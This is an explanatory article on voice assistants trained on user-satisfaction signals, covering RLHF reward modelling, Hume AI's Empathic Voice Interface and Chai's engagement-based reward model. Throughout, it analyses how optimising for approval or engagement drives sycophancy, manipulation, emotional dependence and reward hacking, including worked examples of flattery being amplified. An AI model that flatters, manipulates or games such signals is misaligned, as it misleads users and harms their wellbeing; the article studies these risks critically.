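# Empathic Voice Interfaces and Conversational AI Tuned for User Satisfaction

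## How voice assistants are trained to please their users

A voice assistant is a program that answers aloud when people talk to it. Early ones set timers and read out the weather. Current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can keep up a conversation about nearly anything. More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT, including through dictation, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for its newest voice models. Some want hands-free help, some practise a language, and others chat on the way to work.

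An empathic voice interface is a voice assistant that responds to how the speaker sounds as well as to what they say. A satisfaction signal is anything a user does that the developer reads as approval, such as giving a thumbs-up or a heart, speaking in a pleased tone or sending another message. Developers of both voice and text assistants can collect these signals and train the assistant to produce more replies like the ones users seemed to like. The training method is much the same for speech and text, but the effects on people may differ. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in text chat, so it matters whether a finding comes from speech or text.

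### Two ways to build one

The older design, called a cascade, is a chain of three models. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text while the user is still talking, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a version in which a separate turn-taking model runs beside the recogniser and predicts when the system should respond. At that moment, the language model receives the transcript so far.

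The chain loses the speaker's prosody, meaning the pitch, rhythm, loudness and timbre of speech as distinct from its words. Only text passes between the stages, so emotion and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. "I'm fine" reaches the model as the same two words whether the speaker was cheerful or close to tears. The synthesiser adds prosody to the reply, but can derive it only from the text. A developer can preserve some of the speaker's tone by measuring it separately and passing it along as a written label. The chain does have a real advantage in that people can look inside it. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for programmers, recommends the chain to developers who want to store the transcript, run policy checks on it and let the system speak only once it has an approved answer.

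A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without relying on a transcript in between. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this design preserved details lost in transcription and answered faster. Hume AI, maker of the Empathic Voice Interface discussed in the next section, switched to this design in 2024, according to VentureBeat.

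Access to the audio doesn't guarantee that a model makes use of it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines what there is to gain as an "acoustic surplus":

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

Here $Y$ is what the model has to identify, such as the speaker's emotion, $A$ is the audio, $T$ is the transcript, and $I$ measures how much knowing one narrows down the other. For the topic of a news story, the surplus is near zero because the words already reveal the topic. For emotion and sarcasm it should be large, and a model that receives the audio should do better than one that receives only the transcript. Billa gave four speech models 2,610 spoken lines from the sitcom *Friends* and had them pick one of seven emotions for each. The three open models got between 30 and 44 percent right. The fourth, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 52 percent, the same as a chain working from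 the transcript alone. Gemini did better than the chain on sarcasm, with 68 percent against 60.

The comparison is imperfect because that chain used a different language model from the ones inside the open systems. But Billa also found the literal transcript forming in the internal states of two of the open models, and removing the text-related part of those states made the models perform worse. So at least some speech models behave much like chains whose separate steps are hidden. All four are older models that answer in text, which limits how far the result applies to current voice products.

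### Knowing when to speak

People leave gaps of only 100 to 300 milliseconds between turns in conversation, although producing an utterance takes 600 to 1,500 milliseconds, according to *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025). Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply before the speaker has finished, and they use prosody as well as words to predict when that will be. Voice systems have traditionally used a much cruder method, taking their turn once the user has been silent for a set threshold of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. The system interrupts people mid-thought if the threshold is too low and responds slowly every time if it is too high. A better method, voice activity projection, predicts from the sound alone who will speak in the next few moments.

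Switching to a speech-to-speech model does not by itself solve this, because the model may still have to wait for a detector to decide that the user's turn is over. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time and needs no such detector. GPT‑Live, a full-duplex model that OpenAI launched in July 2026, chooses many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call on another model for harder work, and it says "mhmm" while the user talks. Casual talk remains difficult for turn-taking software in general. *TurnBench* (2026), which tested 14 systems, found that false detections of interruptions were most frequent in casual talk, where listeners make many small sounds of attention without wanting a turn to speak.

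ChatGPT has had all three arrangements, under the names Standard, Advanced and Live. OpenAI plans to keep only Live from 11 December 2026, and TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* collects complaints from a small, vocal group of users. Some find the fillers and interruptions irritating. One had used a particular voice for years and found it comforting, but did not get quite the same experience from the voice of the same name in the new mode. Whether people like a reply evidently depends on its timing and timbre as well as its content.

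### From a corpus to a score

A model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, or the next piece of audio if it handles speech. This makes it fluent but not yet a good assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these answers as ideal responses written by people or existing models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the training data for GPT‑Live include information provided by users, as well as public and licensed sources.

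Examples only go so far, because nobody can write a model answer to everything. It is much easier for a person to look at two answers and say which is better. Developers therefore collect such comparisons and fit a reward model to them, meaning a model that predicts how well a reply will be received. It is usually itself a language model, altered so that it returns a single number. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to people's choices like this:

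$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing replies, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95 percent. Fitting consists of adjusting $r$ until the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. Only differences count (add ten points to every score and nothing changes), so a high score means "people would pick this over the alternatives" and carries no promise that the reply is good.

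The last stage is optimisation against the score. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole process from comparisons onwards goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

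where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The first term is the expected reward: the average score of the replies the model now writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities for replies have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers want the penalty because a reward model is trustworthy only on replies roughly like those in its comparisons. Without it, optimisation tends to find strange text that happens to score well.

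A small calculation shows what the penalty can and can't do. The best possible solution to the objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model answers some question with flattery 10 percent of the time and plainly otherwise, and suppose the flattering reply scores one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of flattery rises to 45 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rises above 99.9 percent. The penalty limits how far the model moves and is blind to direction: it charges as much for drifting towards accuracy as for drifting towards flattery. If the reward model has a small bias, a smaller $\beta$ turns it into a large habit.

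*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, concedes that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, apart from precedent and simplicity. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they actually want. Raising it in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that presents this pipeline as the standard one, has a section on the problem. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) identifies an earlier assumption in the process, that choices between pairs of replies can stand in for human values.

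Even so, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the method with significant improvements in the helpfulness, truthfulness and controllability of language models. Developers can also reward more than user approval. OpenAI combines weighted reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Giving more weight to user approval makes correctness count for relatively less.

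A reward model is also useful without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the system drafts N replies to the same message, scores them all and sends only the one with the highest score. If the reward model again scores flattery highest, the user gets flattery whenever at least one draft flatters. For the model that flatters 10 percent of the time, the chance of this rises from 10 percent with one draft to 34 percent with four and 81 percent with sixteen. Selection can therefore make a rare kind of reply common, provided the model sometimes drafts it.

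### Three kinds of signal

Everything above works equally well whatever the reward model learns to predict. The comparisons may come from paid annotators who judge two replies side by side, or from users who don't know they are supplying data. Users supply three kinds of data.

Explicit signals are ratings given as thumbs, stars or a choice between two answers on the screen. They are useful because the user meant to give an opinion, and OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed, and they give the rating before they have acted on the advice. OpenAI concedes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. Many people never rate anything, so the ratings reflect only the opinions of those who do.

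Behavioural signals record whether people send another message, how long they stay, and whether they come back the next day. They cover all users, including those who never rate a response, but the same act can have opposite causes. A user may send another message because the conversation is going well, or because the first answer was useless and they are trying again. Someone who gets the right answer at once and leaves looks like a failure by these measures. Developers have still built reward models on such signals. The companion-app maker Chai, for example, has used conversation length. Researchers at Meta have instead used heart reactions, which are explicit feedback.

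Voice adds expressive signals, such as a laugh, a sigh or a warmer tone. Users give these without effort, and they can reveal reactions that nobody would bother to type. But people sometimes sound pleased out of politeness, or flat because they are tired, and a false but reassuring answer can make them sound relieved. Systems also misread emotions. In Billa's test, which used seven labels, the best system mislabelled nearly half of the lines, even though the speakers were actors playing emotions for an audience. Specialised tone-reading systems may well do better, but a reward model trained on their output would still learn their mistakes along with the users' feelings.

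### Four meanings of "satisfied"

When a company reports that users are satisfied, it could mean at least four things. Immediate approval is how a person reacts when they receive a reply. Engagement is how much and how often people use the system, which developers measure by time, messages or return visits. A related measure, retention, is the share of users who are still active a set number of days after their first use. Satisfaction on later reflection is what the person would say next week, knowing how things turned out. Wellbeing is how the person's life is going, including their sleep, health and relationships, whether or not they connect it with the assistant.

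Suppose a man who can't sleep opens his voice assistant at one in the morning to talk about a presentation he has to give at nine. The assistant warmly tells him the talk sounds excellent and asks what he plans to say about the budget. His voice relaxes, he gives the reply a thumbs-up, and he talks for another fifty minutes, so approval and engagement are both high. If asked a week later, he might say he wished it had told him to go to bed, or he might remember the conversation fondly. Either way, he slept four hours, and if this is the fifth such night in a row, the reply has harmed him. A duller reply, suggesting that he write down his main worry and put the phone in another room, might have received no thumbs-up and ended the conversation.

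The example leaves open what a developer should do. One night of companionship may have been just what the man needed, and he is an adult who asked for it. The best argument for training on approval is that the judgment comes from the person concerned, so the company doesn't have to decide what is good for people. The counterargument is that his reaction at one in the morning is a poor guide even to what he would think on reflection. Developers could ask him later, but that is slow and expensive, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings arrive within seconds and in large numbers.

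GPT‑Live, a current speech product, shows the same gap between users' immediate approval and their wellbeing. OpenAI had people compare it with the older Advanced mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. They preferred the new model in 75.7 percent of cases, or 69.2 percent for the smaller version that free users get, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. OpenAI also ran safety tests for emotional reliance before launch and announced longer-term monitoring after it. On one of those tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts, the main model scored 0.82 against its predecessor's 0.88, a drop that OpenAI reports as statistically insignificant. Its successor, GPT‑Live‑1.1, reached paying users in October 2026, and kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* lists emotional dependence among four safety areas in which the new versions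 did worse. These tests grade the model's replies and don't measure how those replies affect users' wellbeing.

### Sycophancy, emotional dependence and manipulation

Three risks come up again and again with systems that developers tune in this way, and people often run them together.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. OpenAI also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Warmth alone is not sycophancy, nor is agreeing with a user who is right. In the example, "the talk sounds excellent" is sycophantic only if the talk is not excellent or the assistant has heard too little of it to tell.

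Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when separated from it. OpenAI's safety tests for its text models use a similar concept, "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". Frequent use alone does not make someone dependent. The sleepless man is dependent if he feels that he can't get through a night without the assistant and panics when the service is down.

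Manipulation is influencing a person by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving reasons. If an assistant played on a user's fear of the morning to keep him talking, that would be manipulation even if the talking did him good. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Optimisation favours whatever raises the score, so if anxious people stay longer when something feeds their anxiety, rewarding long conversations also rewards feeding it.

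Sycophancy, dependence and manipulation differ mainly in where one would look for them. Sycophancy is a property of a reply, and a reader who knows the facts can often find it in a single transcript. Dependence develops in a person over time, so researchers have to follow people for weeks and ask them about it. Identifying manipulation requires knowing how the influence worked, which may mean comparing what people do with and without the suspected tactic. Any of the three can occur without the others. Guilt-tripping manipulates people without flattering them, and a lonely person may come to depend on an assistant that has always told them the truth.

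## Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface

Hume AI is a New York company that built the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), a voice assistant designed around the speaker's tone. The company advertised that EVI would learn from people's emotional reactions. Alan Cowen, a psychologist who had led a team on emotion and computing at Google, founded Hume AI in 2021. The company is named after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that emotions drive choice and wellbeing, according to a profile by Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm. Hume AI launched EVI on 27 March 2024 alongside a $50 million funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hume AI raises $50M after building the most realistic generative AI chat* (2024).

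EVI is mainly a service for developers, who build it into their own products, such as customer-service lines or simulators in which managers practise giving feedback to a defensive employee. It can also carry out tasks inside an app. VentureBeat gives the example of a customer asking the second version to change an address. The tests and studies in this section concern speech, though one dispute has centred on faces.

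### From sound to reply

EVI uses a speech recogniser to transcribe what a person says and a second model to measure the tune, rhythm and timbre of the voice. According to Hume AI's *About the Science*, this prosody model produces 48 scores, one for each emotional meaning that people can reliably tell apart in speech. EVI attaches the scores to each sentence. Hume AI acknowledges in its *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* that scores for single words are less stable because they depend heavily on context. Laughs, sighs and gasps need a separate model because they differ acoustically from speech.

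The words and the scores both go to a model that Hume first called an empathic large language model and now calls a speech-language model. The model generates a reply and sets how the synthetic voice should deliver it. If someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, for example, the model receives those words and numbers describing the flatness. Hume wants EVI to answer frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy, and otherwise to match the user's mood, according to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*.

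The first version worked from a transcript with expression scores attached, so it lost any quality of the voice that the scores missed. The second took in audio directly. Cowen's *Introducing EVI 3* describes a later form of this design, in which one model processes a single stream of tokens, small units of text or sound, and predicts each from those before it. A developer's opening instructions can include voice tokens, which set the assistant's speaking style, and the system can add search results to the stream while the assistant is talking. A model that processes audio directly can in principle pick up a hesitation that the scores have no label for. But it is also harder to inspect, because the expression scores developers still receive with each message don't show which features of the sound the reply depended on.

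An outside language model can write the words that EVI speaks. The Decoder reported that the launch demo generated text with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and Hume AI's *Conversational AI with emotional intelligence* lists GPT, Gemini, Llama and others as models developers can plug in. EVI then reads the reply aloud, roughly as an actor reads lines. An outside model is optional for EVI 3, and Hume's own model can start answering before the outside one is ready. EVI 4-mini requires an outside model. When one is used, two companies have trained the assistant, so if it flatters someone, the words probably come from the outside model and the warm delivery from Hume's.

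| Version | Launch | Handling of speech | Outside language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVI 1 | March 2024 | Transcript plus expression scores | Claude 3 Haiku in the demo |
| EVI 2 | 2024 | Direct audio | Supported |
| EVI 3 | May 2025 | One model for text and voice tokens | Optional |
| EVI 4-mini | By January 2026 | Speech-language model, 11 languages | Required |

Hume also advertises that EVI uses tone of voice to detect the end of a turn, which would improve on the silence timers described in the previous section. But Hume AI's *Turn detection*, a guide to the product's settings, defines the end of a turn by a timer. The developer sets how long the user must be silent before EVI starts to reply. Both descriptions can be true if tone helps EVI judge the pause but the timer, which is the part a developer can check, ultimately determines when the turn ends.

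### What "learning from users" means

When the model responds to a user's tone during a conversation, only its input changes, so no learning takes place. Hume documents this part of the product well.

Hume has said little publicly about training EVI on preferences before release. It says that it trained EVI on data from millions of human interactions. On a product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, it mentions millions of expressions, gathered under controlled conditions in dozens of countries, and millions of hours of human interaction. Neither description makes clear how much of the data came from people talking to an AI, or what counted as a good outcome.

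Contrary Research calls the training method "reinforcement learning from human expression" and says it hones the model's output using the preferred qualities of a human voice. Cowen describes the training of EVI 3 in nearly the same terms, and Hume AI's *Announcing EVI 3 API* credits "multimodal reward modeling", presumably a reward model that scores sound as well as words. These descriptions would also fit ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback applied to voices, with paid listeners comparing recordings and choosing the voice they liked better. The method's name suggests that people's laughs and sighs served as the reward, but neither Cowen nor Contrary Research specifies whose preferences were used, or whether they were inferred from such reactions or stated explicitly.

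Hume's boldest claim is that EVI keeps learning after release. In its launch announcement, *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, the company promised that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Cowen added that the AI would update its knowledge of human preferences "with every new person it talks to". Taken literally, this means that a user who sighs at long answers should get shorter ones next week without asking.

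None of the tests that Hume published with EVI 3 examines this. In the main one, people talked to EVI 3 and to OpenAI's GPT‑4o for one to three minutes each, without knowing which was which, and tried to get the AI to say something interesting. They then rated amusement, audio quality, empathy, expressiveness, naturalness, speed and the handling of interruptions, and EVI 3 scored higher on all seven. In another test, people asked EVI 3, GPT‑4o, Gemini and a system from the start-up Sesame to speak in 30 emotions and styles, including "sultry", "pedantic" and "pirate", and rated the performances from 1 to 5. EVI 3 scored highest.

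A third test is more informative because it held the words constant. Participants asked the same question, such as "Can you tell what emotion is in my voice?", while acting one of nine emotions. They rated EVI 3 better than GPT‑4o at recognising eight of the nine. This is some evidence that EVI 3 uses the sound of the voice and not just the transcript, which Billa's experiment with other models gave reason to doubt. The evidence is limited because the emotions were acted and Hume AI, which sells EVI 3, ran the comparison.

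To show that EVI learns from individual users, Hume would need the same people to come back for perhaps ten conversations. Half would talk to a version that updates on their reactions and half to a frozen one, and Hume would check whether the two groups' experiences diverge. Both versions would need the same memory of earlier conversations, since EVI can resume an old chat with its full context, and an assistant that remembers a complaint hasn't necessarily learned anything from the user's tone. Until someone runs a test like that, self-improvement from each user's reactions is advertised but not demonstrated.

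Hume demonstrated EVI 3's quality with ratings from 1 to 5, collected minutes after people first used the system. This is also a little awkward, because Cowen had proposed replacing such ratings.

### The case for training on expressed emotion

At the launch, Cowen complained that AI systems rely on "superficial human ratings and instructions", which are error-prone and miss new ways of making people happy. He wanted AI to learn from "proxies of human happiness" instead. The company derives the general principle from its namesake, arguing in Hume AI's *About* that if emotions drive our choices and wellbeing, they should guide algorithms meant to serve our preferences.

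This approach has much in its favor. Clicks and minutes measure what people do, but people spend plenty of time on things that make them miserable. A voice carries at least some information about how they feel during that time. Like clicks, it covers people who never rate anything. It can also show which part of a reply someone reacted to, such as when they sigh after the second sentence, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole reply. And it can reveal dissatisfaction that a person is too polite or too tired to mention. Cowen gives the example of an AI that uses how someone sounds to work out what frustrates and confuses them.

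Hume AI therefore advises developers to look at more than engagement and retention when they run an A/B test, a live experiment in which users randomly get different versions of a product. Developers can also compare how often people laugh, sigh in frustration, or sound interested or bored. This would help them spot a change that keeps people talking longer but makes them sigh more, which is probably a failure.

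In the strongest form of the argument, expressions serve as early indicators of results that take months to arrive, and a happy voice is not itself the goal. Hume suggests that the maker of an AI tutor could find out which expressions predict students' performance and wellbeing, and train the tutor on those. A puzzled "hmm" just before a student works something out might then count in the tutor's favour, while contented murmurs from a student who spends an hour being given the answers might count against it.

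Hume reports that in one sample model, adding the voice cut errors in classifying the quality of customer-support calls by a factor of 2.8, compared with language alone. In another, adding expression cut the error rate in inferring video bloggers' moods by a factor of 2.4. These are the company's own figures, and call quality is very different from wellbeing, but they support the modest claim that a voice contains information about outcomes that the transcript lacks.

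There is less evidence about the effects of EVI itself. According to an account of its partnership with Anthropic, Hume AI tracks how conversations affect users' overall experience over time, as well as their satisfaction. But the results in that account concern usage and costs. They include about a million conversations totalling nearly two million minutes, many conversations of more than half an hour, and an 80 percent cut in costs. The average conversation therefore lasted about two minutes, which is little time to judge someone's wellbeing. Contrary Research reports a more relevant result from hpy, a software company for therapists, which used Hume's tools to detect patients' moods and saw follow-through on therapeutic tasks rise by 70 percent. This figure concerns what people did after the conversation ended, but it comes without a comparison group or an explanation of how hpy measured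 it.

Hume also promotes EVI for conflicting aims in its sales material. The listed uses include assistants that change their tone "to reduce user frustration or improve engagement". Reducing frustration fits Cowen's argument, but improving engagement is the aim he meant to replace. The technology does not favour either aim.

### The Hume Initiative

Hume addresses concerns about misuse through the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit in which specialists in AI, ethics, social science and law write guidelines for empathic AI. Contrary Research lists its principles as beneficence, emotional primacy, transparency, inclusivity and consent, which together are meant to put emotional wellbeing first.

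The profile also claims that the initiative "enforces" these principles, but mentions no inspections, penalties or complaints procedure. In its instructions to developers, Hume only asks them to follow the guidelines. In practice, Hume seems to hold the power of enforcement because it can refuse to serve a customer, though it also earns money from that customer.

The gap matters because Hume encouraged people to build products such as companions for children and older people and tools for mental wellness. EVI tells users that it is an AI, but at the launch The Decoder asked who would be responsible if users developed an unhealthy dependency on it, and noted that people were likely to confide their most private feelings to it. EVI's design divides that responsibility among three parties, because Hume supplies the voice, another company often supplies the words, and the developer decides what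 the product is for. Some governments have since restricted emotion recognition by law, as a later section explains.

### Does a voice reveal a feeling?

Whether a machine should learn from tone depends partly on what tone conveys. In Cowen's work on this, called semantic space theory, researchers have large numbers of people judge expressions, then work out statistically how many distinct meanings people perceive and how these blend into each other. Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI* summarises the main results for the voice. American listeners distinguished at least 24 meanings in laughs, sighs and similar sounds. A study in five countries found that some meanings of such sounds were shared and others were specific to a culture. When the words were held constant, listeners in the United States and India agreed on at least 12 meanings in prosody.

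The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues are the best-known critics of reading emotions from expressions. They argue that the same emotion looks and sounds different across people and situations, and that one expression can accompany several emotions. For example, some people shout when they are furious and others go quiet. Their best-known review dealt mainly with faces, so it doesn't settle the question for voices, but the same reasoning applies.

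The two sides are largely measuring different things. In an older review of facial and vocal expression, Russell, Bachorowski and Fernandez Dols treat the sender and the receiver separately and argue that the receiver does more than decode a message. Cowen's listening studies concern receivers. If listeners in two countries agree that a recording sounds amused, that establishes what amusement sounds like to them, but not that the speaker was amused or that amused people generally sound that way. Barrett's objection is about inferring the speaker's emotion from the sound.

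On that step, Hume's documentation is close to Barrett's position. The company warns that its 48 labels are proxies for how people tend to describe a pattern of behaviour, not "direct inferences of emotional experience". Cowen has called it a misconception that AI is being built to "measure our emotions", according to Hume AI's *Episode 25 Myths About Emotion Science*. Hume is less careful in its advertising, where it promises to optimise for happiness.

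A defender of Hume could reply that training doesn't need to read anyone's mind. It only has to tell better replies from worse ones on average, and a rather poor detector can do that. Suppose a reply really helps a share $h$ of the people who hear it. Of those it helps, a share $p$ sound pleased, and of those it doesn't help, a share $q$ sound pleased anyway because they are polite or haven't noticed the problem. The share who sound pleased is then

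$$S = p\,h + q\,(1-h) = q + (p-q)\,h$$

If $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, tone is a fairly unreliable guide to any one person. A reply that helps 60 percent of people gets a pleased tone from 60 percent, and one that helps 50 percent gets it from 55 percent, so the better reply still scores higher. As long as $p$ and $q$ are the same for every reply and $p$ is larger, unreliable readings only shrink the gap, and more data makes up for that. Barrett's objection is therefore weaker against training on millions of conversations than against judging an individual job applicant or patient by their voice, where it is serious.

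It does some damage, because $p$ and $q$ differ between groups of people. Imagine a second group who show pleasure less openly, with $p = 0.5$ and the same $q$. A change that helps ten more people in every hundred adds five pleased voices in the first group but only two in the second. A model trained on the pooled total would weight the expressive group two and a half times as heavily and drift towards what that group likes. This would happen even if every voice were read correctly. Developers could correct for it if they knew which group each speaker belonged to and how each group sounds when satisfied. Better data would help. Van Rijn's thesis on emotional prosody develops methods that use people's judgements to guide the collection of recordings, partly to make the collections more representative, but these too capture how voices sound to listeners.

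### Would a pleased voice be harder to game?

The calculation assumed that $q$, the share of unhelped people who sound pleased, is the same for every reply. This is a problem because training will favor replies that raise $q$. Suppose a flattering reply helps only 50 percent of people but lifts $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5. Then 65 percent sound pleased, and the flattering reply scores higher than the one that helped 60 percent. The same calculation applies to a thumbs-up, so the question is whether $q$ is harder to raise when the signal is tone of voice than when it is a button.

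A user's tone of voice is probably a better measure of satisfaction than a thumbs-up in one respect, because it is harder to fake. People sometimes press the button out of politeness while still sounding doubtful, and a system that detects the doubt has information that the rating lacks.

But the model is doing the gaming, not the person, and it can do so by changing what the person actually feels. Someone who believes a false reassurance feels real relief, so even an emotion detector that identified the relief perfectly would reward the falsehood. The model can also influence tone in ways that it can't influence a button press. People tend to sound more cheerful when spoken to cheerfully, and a joke gets a laugh whether or not the advice was good. Users have to decide that a reply deserves a thumbs-up, but they can laugh without making any decision. Users who don't want to supply training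 data can also ignore the buttons, but they can't easily talk without a tone of voice.

On balance, a pleased voice seems no harder to game than a thumbs-up, and in some ways easier, though this is an argument rather than an experimental finding. One could test it by training one copy of a model on ratings and another on vocal reactions, then having independent judges check the accuracy of what each says. A later section describes a four-week trial that bears on the related question of how expressive voices affect their users.

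Hume's suggestion for the AI tutor addresses the problem better than a better detector would. If the reward is a prediction of how the student does months later, the tutor gets no reward for relieving a student with false reassurance, provided the prediction holds. But the developer fits that prediction to conversations with the old tutor. Once training rewards eliciting the expressions that predict success, the new tutor may learn to elicit them in ways unrelated to learning. The developer would then have to keep collecting real outcomes, and much of the appeal of using tone was avoiding that work.

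Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* makes a similar point about the company's competitors: a system built on ad hoc labels can only be tuned towards what those labels capture. This is also true of carefully researched labels, including Hume's, which capture how a voice sounds to listeners.

### From voice product to supplier

On 22 January 2026 Hume AI (2026) announced that Cowen had joined Google, that Google had taken a non-exclusive licence to some of Hume's technology, and that Andrew Ettinger would be the new chief executive. Google did not buy the company. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* and eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) add that the agreement was with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and included several of Hume's engineers. Both take these details from the same Wired report, and Hume's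 announcement mentions neither DeepMind nor the engineers.

Hume has since given up selling a voice assistant. It ended support for the first two versions of EVI on 30 August 2025, according to Hume AI's *EVI Version*. It has now announced that it will end access to the remaining versions and its text-to-speech service on 13 November 2026, and then delete the data in customers' accounts. Ettinger had given a commercial reason in the title of an article that Plushcap's *Hume Blog* dates to April: "Voice Models Are Commoditizing. The Value Is Moving Up the Stack."

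Hume now sells data and tools for training and testing other developers' voice models. Ettinger said in January that the company was on track for more than $100 million of revenue in 2026 from research partnerships with AI laboratories and other companies. Its offerings to them include recordings, annotations and a "voice gym", in which models practise sounding more realistic through reinforcement learning. Hume also still measures expression, and its current service scores speech under 413 names for expressions and 190 for vocal qualities, according to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* markets such scores for guiding live responses and preparing training data. Although EVI has ended, any developer can now buy a stream of measurements of people's emotional reactions and decide what to reward, and outsiders may find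 it harder to see who is doing so than when Hume advertised it on its own product.

Other companies are selling or building voice systems that respond to emotion in different ways. OpenAI's GPT‑Live is a general assistant for the public. Modulate, a Boston company, sells Velma, which analyses the sound of calls directly instead of working from transcripts, according to *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls* (Dina, 2026). Nuance Labs, which three former Apple researchers founded in Seattle in 2025, is developing a single full-duplex model for conversational cues, according to *Seattle’s Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression* (Schlosser, 2026). Some of Microsoft's synthetic voices adjust their tone to emotional cues in the text they read, without analysing any speech.

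Hume tries to compare such systems with its Real World VoiceEQ benchmark, published in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports that existing tests overstate how close voice AI is to human performance in real conversations, and that some speech-to-speech systems still follow the words but overlook the tone. A Google text-to-speech model topped the benchmark's leaderboard in September. Google also licenses Hume's technology and employs its founder. These ties don't make the ranking wrong, but they are a reason to want a second ranking from an independent source.

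## Reward models built from user reactions at Chai and Meta

Hume AI published no test of its claim that EVI learned from users' reactions. Two other companies have trained reward models on reactions and measured the effect on live users, though in text chat, which has no tone of voice. Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbot characters, predicted whether a user would keep writing, while Meta predicted whether a user would give a reply a heart.

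### Chai: predicting another message

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an experiment on Chai's app, where people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The experiment is old for this field, and the chatbot, a version of GPT-J with six billion parameters, was small by current standards. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland.

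Chai wanted to know which replies were engaging without paying people to rank them, so it took the labels from what users did next. If a conversation contains $N$ replies from the bot, reply number $i$ gets the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N-i$ is the number of messages the user sent after that reply. With $K=1$, a reply counts as engaging if the user answered it at all. With $K=2$, which worked best, the last two replies of every conversation count as failures and everything before them as a success. The rule mislabels good replies that end a conversation and bad ones that prompt complaints, but Chai was betting that such mistakes would wash out in a large enough dataset.

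The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the bot, so a conversation with twenty replies appeared twenty times. The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, which read the last part of a conversation and estimated the probability that the newest reply deserved a 1. The app used these estimates for best-of-N selection, sending the highest-scoring of four drafts from GPT-J without changing the chatbot model itself.

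To measure the effect, Chai randomly gave some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the chatbot without it, and compared the length of their conversations over at least twelve hours. Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average conversation length, which reached roughly 50 percent with 24 million examples. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points.

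Irvine and colleagues put the largest gain at 70 percent in their summary, but that number doesn't appear in their detailed results. It may come from drafting sixteen replies instead of four, which lengthened conversations by a further 14 percent. Combining that with the best four-draft result gives about 71 percent. The paper also has the placeholder "X%" where some results should be, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

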